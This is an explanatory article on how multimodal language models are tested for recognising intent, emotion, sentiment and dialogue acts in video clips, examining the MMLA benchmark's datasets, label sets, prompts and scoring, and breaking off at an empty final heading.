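# Evaluating multimodal language models on intent, emotion and conversation: benchmark design, zero-shot testing and comparison with fine-tuned models

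## What the tests ask and which models take them

A multimodal large language model is a language model that takes images, video or sound as well as text. Researchers test such models by giving them a short video clip of someone speaking and asking what the speaker wants, feels or is doing in the conversation. The model picks an answer from a fixed list called the label set. The researchers compare it with the gold label, the answer that counts as correct, usually because most human annotators chose it. *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MMLA, one of the broadest tests of this kind. MMLA combines nine existing datasets and covers six aspects of an utterance, which is a single stretch of speech by one speaker.

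### Six labels for one clip

In an invented four-second clip, a counsellor has just suggested that a client keep a diary of his drinking. The client leans back, looks at the ceiling and answers in a flat voice, "Great idea. I'm sure a diary will help." The table gives a plausible label for the clip on each of MMLA's six dimensions, alongside the label a person might choose from the words alone.

| Dimension | What the annotator decides | With face and voice | From the words alone |
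|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the speaker is after | taunt | praise |
| Dialogue act | What kind of move the utterance makes | statement-opinion | statement-opinion |
| Emotion | What the speaker feels | anger | joy |
| Sentiment | Whether the opinion is favourable | negative | positive |
| Speaking style | Sarcastic or sincere; humorous or serious | sarcastic, serious | sincere, serious |
| Communication behaviour | How a client's words bear on changing a habit | sustain | change |

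Intent is the purpose behind an utterance. MMLA takes its intent labels from two datasets of television clips. The first, *MIntRec* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), uses clips from the sitcom *Superstore* and defines twenty intents, of which eleven express an attitude (such as complain, praise and joke) and nine get something done (such as advise, prevent and ask for help). Its example of "taunt" is complimenting someone with a negative expression, as the client does. *MIntRec* also describes a clip in which the words suggest a complaint, but the speaker's cheerful face and tone show that it is a joke. According to the paper, text alone may be enough to recognise thanking or apologising, while recognising joking or taunting may require several channels together.

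A dialogue act is the kind of move an utterance makes in a conversation, such as a question or an apology. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, 2000) defines it as the meaning of an utterance "at the level of illocutionary force", a philosophers' term for what a person does in saying something. The client states an opinion whether or not he means it, so his dialogue act stays the same when his intent changes. The same intent can also be expressed through different dialogue acts. Someone who wants help with a heavy box may ask a question ("Could you take this end?"), give a command ("Take this end") or make a statement ("I can't hold this much longer").

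The label sets for intents and dialogue acts overlap. MMLA uses twelve dialogue acts, which Saha, Patra and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Emotion-aided Multi-modal Dialogue Act Classification*, selected from a list of 42 that Stolcke and colleagues had also used. Greeting, apologising and agreeing are among these twelve and also among the intents. Tone can change the act as well. Saha and colleagues note that "Ya right" is agreement when sincere and disagreement when sarcastic, and an annotator who followed them might mark the client's line as disagreement too. Stolcke and colleagues' annotators labelled telephone conversations from transcripts. When the team relabelled a subset with the sound on, it estimated that listening would change at most 2% of the labels for most acts, and up to 10% for agreements and for backchannels (small signals such as "uh-huh"). This suggests that most dialogue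 acts can be identified from the words alone, although the figures may not carry over to sitcoms, whose characters are probably more sarcastic than strangers chatting on the telephone.

Emotion and sentiment are also easy to confuse. Emotion is the speaker's inner state, and sentiment is the direction of the speaker's opinion. A critic who calmly remarks that a film is dull expresses negative sentiment and hardly any emotion. Anger, fear and sadness tend to go with negative sentiment, so a sentiment label cannot separate them, and surprise can accompany positive or negative sentiment. Many emotion labels come from the psychologist Paul Ekman's six categories, which *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. MELD, a dataset of scenes from *Friends*, uses these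 six plus "neutral". IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted two-person dialogues, offers angry, happy, sad, neutral, frustrated and excited in MMLA's version. The client would be labeled angry under MELD's categories and probably frustrated under IEMOCAP's.

MMLA tests speaking style with two yes-or-no questions, one about humour and one about sarcasm, each with its own dataset. Its communication behaviour labels come from motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit. Client talk is labelled "change" if it leans towards changing, "sustain" if it leans towards carrying on as before, and "neutral" otherwise. Therapist talk is labelled "question", "input", "reflection" or "other". The reply "You've tried this before and it didn't work" would be a reflection, because it restates what the client meant.

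### How a clip becomes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments of words, so a video clip needs to be in a form the model can process alongside them. *OmniScope* (2026) describes the usual design, using the open model Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. A vision encoder turns video frames into lists of numbers, and an audio encoder does the same for the sound. A projector then converts both into the format that the language model uses for words. The system divides the clip into short time windows and puts the picture and sound from each window side by side, so that a raised eyebrow appears near the syllable it accompanied.

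The models receive each video clip as a handful of still frames. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default and may lose detail in fast action. Testers can request a higher rate. *SyncRA* (2026), a study of timing in omni-models (models that take text, images, video and sound), trained Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on two frames per second. These rates suit long videos, but MIntRec clips last only 2.4 seconds on average. At Gemini's default rate, a typical clip yields two or three frames, and a quick roll of the eyes can fall between them.

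The audio encoder in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) divides sound more finely, producing one token for about every 160 milliseconds, or roughly fifteen for a 2.4-second clip. But many tests leave the sound out. MMLA's experimental set-up lists only text and video as the contents of each sample, even though its prompt includes an instruction to use the "textual, visual, and audio content". A model tested this way receives the client's face and words but not his flat voice.

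The prompt usually includes a written transcript of what is said, so the model doesn't have to recognise speech. A text-only model receives only the transcript and the question. Newer tests often compare several kinds of model. In *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), a test of understanding what users want from an assistant, most systems took both sound and video, GPT-Realtime-2 and Kimi-Audio took only sound, and GPT-5.4 took automatic transcripts with sentence timings.

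The answer comes out as text, one token at a time. Wu and colleagues write the step as

$$r_i = \arg\max_{r \in V} \pi_\theta(r \mid Q, X, R_{<i})$$

Here Q is the question, X is the clip with its transcript, and R<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the tokens generated so far. The model π, with parameters θ, gives every token r in its vocabulary V a probability, and the most probable one becomes the next token of the answer. A label such as "taunt" takes only a few steps. The prompt lists the permitted labels, which makes them likely, but the formula doesn't restrict the output to them, so a model can still produce "sarcastic remark" or a refusal.

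### Untrained and trained scores

A dataset's clips normally fall into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose between settings and versions of the model, and they hold back the test set for the final score. MIntRec splits its 2,224 clips 3:1:1, which leaves 445 for the test set.

Accuracy is the share of test clips on which the model's answer matches the gold label. A model that gets 282 of MIntRec's 445 test clips right has an accuracy of 63.4%. Every clip counts equally, so common labels affect accuracy more than rare ones.

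In zero-shot inference, the model gets an instruction, the clip and the label set, but no worked examples, and it has not been trained on the dataset. It relies on its earlier, general training, so "untrained" here means only that it was not trained on the task.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task. Training adjusts the parameters to make each example's gold label a more probable answer to its prompt. In MMLA, this produces a separate version of the model for each task.

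In MMLA, instruction tuning means fine-tuning a single model on the training data of all the tasks together. The prompt for each clip specifies the question and the label set. Elsewhere, the term often means general training in following instructions, which most models in a zero-shot test have already had.

### From fused networks to prompted models

Researchers began comparing zero-shot models with trained ones only recently, because for a long time every system was trained for its task. In 2000 Stolcke and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the words, prosody (the pitch and rhythm of the voice) and the usual order of dialogue acts. Given accurate transcripts, it labelled the dialogue act correctly for 71% of utterances, compared with 35% for chance and 84% for humans.

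Neural networks later took over, and the system that Saha and colleagues built in 2020 is typical of the period. One ready-made tool turned the words into numbers, another measured the voice, and an image-recognition network described each video frame. A small network then learned how much weight to give each channel and passed the result to a final layer that classified the dialogue act and the emotion. Such a network can answer only the questions it was trained on. To add "frustrated" to the list of emotions, researchers have to rebuild and retrain the final layer. In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this dependence on fixed inputs and outputs the main weakness of the older models.

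The older work also left it unclear what face and voice contribute. In the 2022 MIntRec study, fusion networks that added them to text did only 1 to 2% better than text alone, and the best network stayed far below human performance. The small gain doesn't show whether the networks made poor use of face and voice or the words were already enough to identify most of the labels.

Large language models could attempt a task from a short description, without first being trained on it, and their results were naturally compared with those of existing trained networks. *MIntRec2.0* (2024), which extended the intent list to thirty, found that ChatGPT still had difficulty when it worked from text with little prior knowledge of the task. Vaiani, Cagliero and Garza (2024), in *Emotion Recognition from Videos Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked Video-LLaVA to rate seven emotions from 0 to 1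 in recordings of people reacting to short videos. Its ratings matched the participants' own reports less closely than those of the best trained systems did, though the training set held 15,806 labelled recordings and Video-LLaVA was given only a single question. Later studies found much the same, and Zhang and colleagues report a consensus that multimodal models without task-specific training do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks.

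Because these models have no fixed output layer, testers could also ask them for more than a label. IntentBench, which *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) examines, contains questions about complex social interactions in video with sound. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no written questions. The models watch a video in which someone speaks, and must either give a useful reply or stay silent. The same request can call for different replies in different scenes. For example, a painter might wonder aloud what to do with the empty space on a table. The right answer is to work there if the painter is still painting, but to show the pictures there if visitors have come to see them. The team tested 30 configurations of current omni-models, including Gemini and Qwen-Omni. The best, Gemini3.7-Flash, addressed the right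 request in the right way in 74.4% of the judgments, but its reply met the requirements of the scene in only 42.6%.

MMLA's models are older than these, but it tested the same models on the same clips with and without fine-tuning, which makes the comparison unusually direct. GPT-4o had the best zero-shot result, at 52.6%. Qwen2-VL-72B came within a tenth of a point of that without fine-tuning and reached 69.18% with it. A model can get the example of the client and his diary wrong because it misses the sarcasm, or because it detects the sarcasm but answers "complain" where the annotators voted for "taunt". Fine-tuning might fix either fault, and accuracy counts both fixes alike, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from understanding the clips better and how much from learning to choose the annotators' labels.

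## How clips, labels and questions are put together

To build MMLA, Zhang and colleagues cleaned samples from nine public datasets, aligned each transcript with its video and sound, and used the same prompt format for every task. MMLA has 61,016 utterances in 76.6 hours of video, with 12,093 set aside for testing. The footage, clip boundaries and nearly all the labels come from the original datasets, so what MMLA's scores can measure depends largely on how those datasets were made.

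| Dataset | Dimension | Source | Labels | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIntRec | Intent | TV series | 20 | 445 |
| MIntRec2.0 | Intent | TV series | 30 | 2,033 |
| MELD | Dialogue act | TV series | 12 | 1,998 |
| IEMOCAP | Dialogue act | Acted dialogues | 12 | 1,884 |
| MELD | Emotion | TV series | 7 | 2,610 |
| IEMOCAP | Emotion | Acted dialogues | 6 | 1,650 |
| MOSI | Sentiment | YouTube | 2 or 3 | 686 |
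| CH-SIMS v2.0 | Sentiment | TV series, films | 2 or 3 | 1,034 |
| UR-FUNNY-v2 | Humour | TED talks | 2 | 994 |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm | TV series | 2 | 138 |
| Anno-MI, client | Communication behaviour | YouTube, Vimeo | 3 | 1,129 |
| Anno-MI, therapist | Communication behaviour | YouTube, Vimeo | 4 | 1,140 |

The test items in the table add up to 15,741. MMLA's official total is lower because it includes MELD and IEMOCAP only once each. The table lists both datasets twice, once with dialogue-act labels and once with emotion labels.

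### Choosing the footage

Television suits this kind of research because the sound is clean, the camera usually shows the speaker's face, and sitcom characters taunt, joke and apologize more often than most people do. Actors speak in about three quarters of the test items in the table, including every item on intent, dialogue act and emotion.

Actors perform a feeling so that an audience will recognise it, while people in ordinary conversation often play theirs down. A high score on MELD therefore shows that a model can recognise emotions performed by professional actors, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell when, say, a customer is politely losing patience. Scripts and plot summaries of famous series are also widely available online. If a model's general training included the plot of a *Friends* episode, it could answer a question about a scene correctly without using the clip.

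Zhang and colleagues describe the YouTube videos in MOSI and the counselling sessions in Anno-MI as real-world footage. MOSI's speakers give their opinions alone, so the counselling sessions are the only conversations in that group. UR-FUNNY, which uses TED talks, labels a passage as humorous if there is a marker for audience laughter at the punchline. A joke that got no laugh would presumably count as serious. This method makes it easy to label nearly 10,000 passages, but the dataset then measures whether a TED audience laughed. If the laughter stays in the recording, it could also reveal the label to a model that receives sound.

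Other teams start from natural footage. According to *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), Social-IQ has about 1,250 YouTube clips of roughly 20 seconds each and some 7,500 multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions. *SONIC-O1* (2026) has 4,958 human-checked questions about natural interactions, in recordings of up to an hour. Such footage can include the interruptions and half-hidden feelings that scripts tend to leave out. Its gold labels are less certain, however, because annotators can only infer whether a stranger on YouTube was joking, while the writers of a sitcom knew which lines were jokes.

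Labelling new footage is expensive, so benchmarks often reuse the same clips. MELD is also one of the twelve emotion datasets in MMEVerse, the collection introduced by *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) draws on MELD too, and Wu and colleagues list it among the sources of MME-Emotion, another 2026 benchmark. Because these benchmarks share a source, a model that does well on all of them has not passed independent tests.

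### Cutting out the utterance

Benchmark designers then cut the footage into utterances and decide how much of the surrounding conversation to keep. Average clip lengths in MMLA range from 2.4 seconds in MIntRec to 9.1 seconds for the therapists in Anno-MI. Short clips are easier to label because a speaker rarely changes intent within three seconds. Some clips seem to be cut incorrectly, though. The longest therapist clip runs for almost 22 minutes, but no therapist transcript exceeds 205 words, which take about a minute and a half to say. One MELD clip lasts five minutes, although the longest MELD transcript has 72 words. If a model receives a few evenly spaced frames from such a clip, hardly any of them will show the speaker during the utterance.

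MMLA's prompt template has a slot named "context", but it holds only the utterance, without the earlier turns that contain the deciding evidence for some labels. "Yes" is an answer after "Did you lock the door?", an agreement after "This film is terrible", and may be only a backchannel in the middle of someone's long story. Anno-MI's "reflection" label has the same problem, because a therapist's sentence reflects the client's words only if the client said something similar.

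Zhang and colleagues report the number of annotators for most of the datasets, but not how much of each scene the annotators watched. If the annotators followed the whole conversation, the model has to match labels based on evidence it doesn't receive, and a person given only the same clip might also do badly. Fine-tuning can teach a model that a bare "yes" usually has one particular label in this dataset, which raises the score without supplying the missing turns or improving the model's grasp of the conversation.

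### Fixing the label set

MELD's labels include Ekman's six universal emotions. IEMOCAP originally had nine emotion categories, and MMLA follows earlier work in using six, only three of which are on Ekman's list. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that both datasets contain all six of Ekman's emotions. MER-UniBench, a benchmark released with *AffectGPT* (2025), similarly lists clips from the MER2023 dataset under "basic emotion recognition", though their labels include worry and leave out fear and disgust.

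| Ekman | MELD | IEMOCAP in MMLA | MER2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | anger | angry | angry |
| disgust | disgust | – | – |
| fear | fear | – | – |
| happiness | joy | happy | happy |
| sadness | sadness | sad | sad |
| surprise | surprise | – | surprised |
| *not on Ekman's list* | neutral | neutral, frustrated, excited | neutral, worry |

Because of this mismatch, an average of the emotion scores on IEMOCAP and MELD combines two different tests. IEMOCAP can't show how well a model recognises Ekman's emotions, because half of them are never the right answer. It also requires models to tell "happy" from "excited", which Ekman's list doesn't separate and MELD's annotators would probably both have labelled "joy". A model could therefore interpret a delighted face the same way in both datasets and be right in only one.

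A narrower label set also means fewer clips. MMLA has dialogue-act labels for 9,416 IEMOCAP utterances but emotion labels for only 7,532. Presumably the remaining utterances expressed an emotion outside the six labels, or the annotators couldn't agree on one. MMLA also leaves out MIntRec2.0's "out-of-scope" utterances, whose intent fits none of that dataset's thirty labels. This makes scoring simpler because every remaining clip has a correct label on the list, but it means MMLA can't test whether a model detects that no label fits, a situation that would be common in real use.

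*OV-MER* (2024) replaces the fixed list of emotions with an open vocabulary, so both the annotators and the model may name any emotions, and as many as they like. The client who drawls "Great idea" about his drinking diary could be labelled irritated, resigned and slightly amused. Most emotion datasets restrict annotators to a few basic emotions and then take a majority vote, which loses mixed and subtle feelings. The first open-vocabulary dataset, OV-MERD, had 332 clips labelled by human annotators. The version in MER-UniBench has 532, from films and television series, or about 4% of the 12,799 test samples that *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) counts in that benchmark. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) still used the same 532 clips as its open-vocabulary test.

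Marking answers is the main difficulty, since someone has to decide whether "annoyed" matches "irritated". One of Gao and colleagues' measures places each emotion word on three scales and gives more credit for closer words, so confusing surprise with joy loses fewer marks than confusing anger with joy.

### From ratings and votes to a gold label

Annotators for MOSI and CH-SIMS v2.0 rated the strength of the sentiment, on a scale that Zhang and colleagues give as −3 to 3, instead of choosing from a list. MMLA converts the ratings into two or three classes, such as positive, neutral and negative, so a model can answer with a single word and be scored on accuracy, as in the other tasks. But "the best film I've ever seen" and "it was all right, I suppose" may then have the same label, and a model gets no credit for recognising which speaker is more enthusiastic. A tiny misjudgement near zero,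 however, counts as a complete error. With only two classes, a clip rated exactly zero has to be assigned to one of them or left out of the test.

*MMAFFBen* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) kept both kinds of label for the original CH-SIMS. It tested models on the three classes and on intensity, which has eleven steps from −1 to 1 in that dataset, and measured how strongly the models' intensity scores correlated with the annotators'.

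A single label for the whole clip also doesn't show which channel it came from. For *EmoMM* (2026), annotators labelled the transcript, the sound and the video separately, for 2,000 clips from each of MOSI and CH-SIMS v2.0. They finished one channel for all their clips before starting the next, so that the words of a clip would not influence how they judged the face. Researchers can use such labels to find clips where the label for the words differs from the label for the face. MMLA's labels don't allow this, so researchers can't separate its sentiment score into clips where the face mattered and clips where the words were enough.

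How annotators are questioned can also change the label. For some large image datasets, annotators saw a picture with one proposed emotion and were asked whether it fit. For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) took 10,344 images from two such datasets and asked 20 people per image to tick every emotion they felt, from a list of eight. The emotion with the most votes matched the old label for only 48.49% of the images. In a follow-up on 120 of the mismatches, new participants preferred the new label in 57% of their judgments and the old one in 30%.

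The 48.49% overstates how bad the old labels were, because the team deliberately chose many doubtful cases. At least one of three language models had rejected the old label for about half of the selected images, compared with about a quarter of the images in the source test sets. The images are also stills, and their labels describe the viewer's feelings, whereas MMLA's describe the speaker's. Still, the result shows that people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. More than ten of the 20 annotators chose the same emotion for only 47% of the images, so Chen and colleagues test whether models can predict both the winning emotion and the whole distribution of votes.

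Newer benchmarks use models for part of the annotation. Peng and colleagues kept the original emotion labels in MMEVerse but generated new descriptions of the clips. Software picks the frame with the strongest facial movements, models describe the face, the scene and the voice, and GPT-4o merges the results into one text. This method can describe well over 100,000 clips, but a description built around one frame can easily miss an expression that changes slowly.

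GPT-5.4 drafted the emotion labels in E3mo-Bench by merging notes from a vision model and an audio model, and people then checked them. The team later tested GPT-5.4 on the benchmark, and it scored 61.52% at naming the emotions a video arouses in its viewers, ahead of every open model in the comparison. GPT-5.4 may be better at the task, but human checkers also tend to leave a plausible draft unchanged, which would favour the model that wrote it.

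E3mo-Bench also has numerical ratings for valence (how pleasant a feeling is), arousal (how agitated) and dominance (how much in control). People find it hard to use such scales consistently. Fifteen volunteers rated 400 videos from 1 to 9, and the team kept the 383 on which they agreed well. For the other 2,141 videos, annotators only compared two at a time. If videos i and j have the unknown scores μ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub>, the probability that an annotator picks i is

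$$p^{+}_{ij} = \Lambda(\mu_i - \mu_j - \delta)$$

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and δ is a margin that allows for ties. If the margin is 0.5 and one video scores two points higher than the other, annotators would pick the higher-scoring video about 82% of the time, pick the lower-scoring one about 8% of the time, and call a tie otherwise. The method finds the scores that best explain the annotators' choices. The 383 rated videos keep their scores throughout, which fixes the scale.

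### Splitting the data

Even when a split keeps test clips out of training, the two sets may share other features, such as speakers. MIntRec's clips all come from *Superstore*, so the same cast appears in both sets. Fine-tuning can teach a model how a particular character delivers a taunt, which a model tested zero-shot has no chance to learn from the training clips. Results on MIntRec therefore can't show how much of the gain from fine-tuning would carry over to unfamiliar speakers.

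MMLA also seems to use some of the same clips for training in one task and testing in another. The dialogue-act version of MELD has 9,989 utterances, exactly as many as the training set of the emotion version. Most likely, Zhang and colleagues used dialogue-act labels that existed only for MELD's training set, and that set was then split again. In that case, the 1,998 dialogue-act test clips are also emotion training clips. This wouldn't affect supervised fine-tuning, where each task has its own model, but the combined training data for instruction tuning would include the test clips and their transcripts, paired with a different question.

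Benchmarks split the same dataset differently. MMLA tests emotion recognition on 1,650 IEMOCAP utterances, while MMEVerse uses 1,241 from a single recording session. Two papers can therefore report accuracy "on IEMOCAP" using different clips, and sometimes different label sets. MMEVerse also adds the validation clips of several datasets to its test sets, which makes them larger but leaves those clips unavailable for choosing between versions of a model. Its 18 test sets contain 36,133 items in total.

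### Turning labels into questions

MMLA's template lists the labels but doesn't define them. A model that relies on their everyday meanings might reasonably label MIntRec's sour-faced compliment a "joke" rather than a "taunt". Anno-MI uses "sustain" and "input" as technical terms that few people outside counselling would understand. A zero-shot score therefore depends partly on how closely a label's ordinary meaning matches the annotators' guidelines.

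A benchmark can also arrange its questions by difficulty. EmoBench-M has three levels: recognising emotions, following them through a conversation, and working out feelings that depend on the social and cultural setting. *EmoTrans* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 3,274 questions about how emotions change in 1,000 clips, most of them two to six seconds long. The four kinds of question require a model to say whether a person's emotion changes, name the emotions before and after, explain the change, and predict the next emotion from the part of the clip before it.

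These questions cover something that one label per clip can't, but the selection of clips makes them easier in some ways. Three annotators judged about 15,000 candidate videos, and a video could stay only if all three agreed on whether an emotion changed, so doubtful cases are missing. A change also has to be from one of seven categories to another, so growing anger doesn't count. The emotion changes in 724 of the 1,000 clips, so a model could get about 72% on the first task by always answering "yes", the most common label. This accuracy is called the majority baseline. In the prediction task a change always follows, so the current emotion is never the right answer, and a model that recognises it can rule out one of the seven options.

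Gao and colleagues generate most of their 12,314 questions from the labels by fixed rules, which lets them balance the answers so that a model gains no advantage by always answering "yes". Their benchmark compares emotions that people in a video express with emotions that the video evokes in its viewers. They sorted the videos partly with a face detector, putting those with a visible face in the "expressed" group. A difference in a model's scores between the two groups may therefore be due to the presence of a face as much as to the kind of emotion.

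Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *HumanOmniV2*, introduced IntentBench to test whether models understand complex intentions and emotions. They were concerned about shortcuts, where a model answers without using the important evidence in the video. As *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* describes it, the benchmark has 2,689 questions from three sources:

- Social-IQ 2.0 supplies 2,356 multiple-choice questions about 300 videos of social situations.
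- EMER supplies 133 videos, each with six possible emotions, of which more than one may be right.
- MDPE supplies 200 videos of people who are telling the truth or lying to various degrees, and the model has to say whether the speaker is lying.

The overall score depends mostly on Social-IQ 2.0, which makes up 87% of the questions. The emotion questions give credit for partly correct answers. *THG-Omni* (2026), a model trained for such questions, scores 86.26% on them with partial credit and 66.17% if every emotion has to be right.

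For the Social-IQ questions, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o without the video to find wrong options that were too easy to rule out. They replaced these with correct answers to other questions about the same video, and 54% of the questions now have at least one such option. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) used a similar method for *SocialIQA*, a text-only test of social common sense. People tend to write wrong answers in a recognisable style, so the team asked them to answer a related question correctly and used that answer as a wrong option for the original question.

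The method has an extra advantage with video because a swapped-in option is true of the scene, so a model can't reject it just because nothing like it happens. But the option may not fit the question. One example on Hugging Face's *HumanOmniV2* page asks about the relationship between two people. Two of the four options are that the people want to draw attention to a product and that they are promoting a different product. Neither describes a relationship, so both look as if they belong to other questions. Anyone who notices this can discard them without watching the video and has an even chance of guessing the answer.

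## Zero-shot testing, from prompt to scored answer

To test a model zero-shot, researchers send it a prompt with the clip, let it generate text, and use a program to match the text to a label. Choices at each step can raise or lower the score without any change in the model.

### The prompt

MMLA uses one template for all its tasks. For the clip of the client and his diary, the prompt would start by introducing a video in which the speaker says, "Great idea. I'm sure a diary will help." It would then ask for the speaker's intent, based on the words, the picture and the sound, and list MIntRec's twenty labels. The answer must give a single label in the form "intent: taunt". For multimodal models, Zhang and colleagues put a marker for the video before this text. The text-only models appear to have received the same wording without the marker, so their prompt mentioned a video they weren't given.

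The template has no marker for sound, and probably none of the models received the clips' audio. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists which channels each model in its test received. VideoLLaMA2-7B and MiniCPM-V-2.6, which MMLA also tested, received video and text but no sound, as did Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to MMLA's Qwen2-VL. Without the audio of the client's flat voice, a model may respond that it lacks the evidence, or it may guess his tone from the words. The prompt in *EmoMM* deals with this by naming the channels that are present and forbidding the model to assume others or invent details.

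Prompts differ in other ways too. EmoBench-M puts a letter before each option and asks for no explanation. *MME-Emotion* (2025) addresses the model as an expert in emotion recognition and asks it to think step by step, then put its final answer between tags so a program can find it.

### From generated text to a label

Instead of always taking the most probable token, some tests pick tokens at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how much more often. If the model gives token i a raw score z<sub>i</sub>, the token's probability at temperature T is

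$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "taunt" a probability of 60% and "joke" 40% will answer "joke" in about two runs out of five. At a temperature of 0.6, it will do so in about one run out of three. Hu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 in EmoBench-M. When they ran Gemini-2.0-Flash five times and took the most common answer to each question, its score on each of the benchmark's three levels stayed within one point of the single-run score. But the score can stay almost the same even if many individual answers change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong.

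Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency directly, on 544 easy questions about things like the number of mugs in a picture. They ran each question n = 6 times. If c of the answers are right, ordinary accuracy is c/n, and the probability that k answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has an accuracy of 83%, but four of those tries picked at random will all be correct only a third of the time. One test groups its questions into sets of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary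 questions. MMLA reports ordinary accuracy, which doesn't measure whether a model that answers "taunt" once would do so again.

Next, a program compares the model's answer with the label set. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, ignore capitalization and accept an exact match or a label inside a longer answer. When the prompt has no list of labels, they also accept some synonyms. They count everything else as wrong. Searching for a label inside a longer answer can produce false matches, because "disagreement" contains "agreement", and both are dialogue acts in MMLA.

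Iyer and colleagues tested seven open text-only models on 36,308 Reddit comments with 28 possible labels. When the prompt didn't list the labels, 18.5% to 49.3% of the answers matched none of them. For example, one model answered "Positive Emotional State" for a comment that annotators had labelled "love". With the list, the unmatched share fell below 3% for five of the seven models, and accuracy rose from at most 16.1% to between 20.6% and 26.5% for the six larger models. But the numbers the models computed internally for each comment grouped by emotion in nearly the same way with and without the list. The list seems mainly to have helped the models name emotions in the permitted words.

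Even with the list, all six did worse than a program that always answers "neutral", which would be right for 35% of the comments. A prompt can push a model towards that answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same 28 labels and tells models to choose "neutral" if the text expresses no specific emotion. When "neutral" is the most common gold label, this instruction could raise accuracy without helping the model recognise emotions.

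Testers can also repeat the prompt when a model gives an invalid answer. *Donate or Create?* (2025), a study of emotion in social media posts, prompted each model up to 30 times per post to get five valid answers, and dropped two models whose answers were almost never usable. Suppose a model gives a valid label for 80% of clips and is right on 60% of those. If testers count the other clips as wrong, its accuracy is 48%. If they keep asking and the model does equally well on the other clips, its accuracy is 60%. The lower figure measures how the system performs as it stands, while the higher one is closer to what it can recognise.

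### MMLA's scores without training

The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on MMLA. The number before "B" is the size of the model in billions of parameters.

| Model | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | video and text | 52.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | video and text | 52.6 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | video and text | 52.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | video and text | 51.6 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | text | 50.3 |
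| Qwen2-7B | text | 48.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | video and text | 47.1 |
| Llama3-8B | text | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | video and text | 43.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | video and text | 42.8 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6-8B | video and text | 37.0 |

InternLM2.5, which received only text, scored within about two points of multimodal models ten times its size. Of the five multimodal models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2-VL-7B beat any of the three text-only models of that size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal models make poor use of non-verbal evidence until they are trained on data from the task.

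That may be right, but the ranking could have other explanations. Four of the five smaller multimodal models use a Qwen2 language model, so the fairest comparison is with Qwen2-7B. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.3 points lower, LLaVA-Video-7B 5.1 and MiniCPM 11.4. All of them had the words as well as the video, so something made them worse at using the words. The extra training that taught them to process pictures may have weakened their ability to follow an instruction or pick from a list. Running the same models without the video would help to separate this effect from a failure to read faces.

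The large models' results are also hard to interpret, because MMLA has no text-only model above 8B. The 72B models' small lead over InternLM2.5 may come entirely from their size rather than from the video. The video may also have contained little useful information, since the clips were short and silent.

Repeating one label can also affect a model's score. Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model, had the lowest average (22.1%) but scored 57.0% on the counselling clients' talk, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B at 53.9%, presumably because it repeated the most common label. Answers outside the label list affected both kinds of model. The F1 scores for sarcasm imply that MiniCPM, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B each gave at least one answer that was neither "sarcastic" nor "sincere".

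For some videos, GPT-4o answered that it couldn't determine the label from the information it had. Zhang and colleagues kept changing the prompt until GPT-4o always chose a label from the list, but they don't describe doing this for any other model. Other models could still lose marks for unusable answers, so the revision favours GPT-4o in the ranking. GPT-4o leads Qwen2-VL-72B by less than a tenth of a point, or at most about 16 of the 15,741 test items, so a few lucky guesses on videos it had first refused to label could account for the lead.

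The team seems to have revised the prompt because GPT-4o refused to answer, not because its answers were wrong. This is much less serious than tuning a prompt for accuracy on the test set. The revision also helps to show what GPT-4o can recognise, which can't be measured when it refuses. But some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because a model that has to judge a voice it can't hear lacks information, and noticing this doesn't raise its accuracy score.

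### What else moves the score

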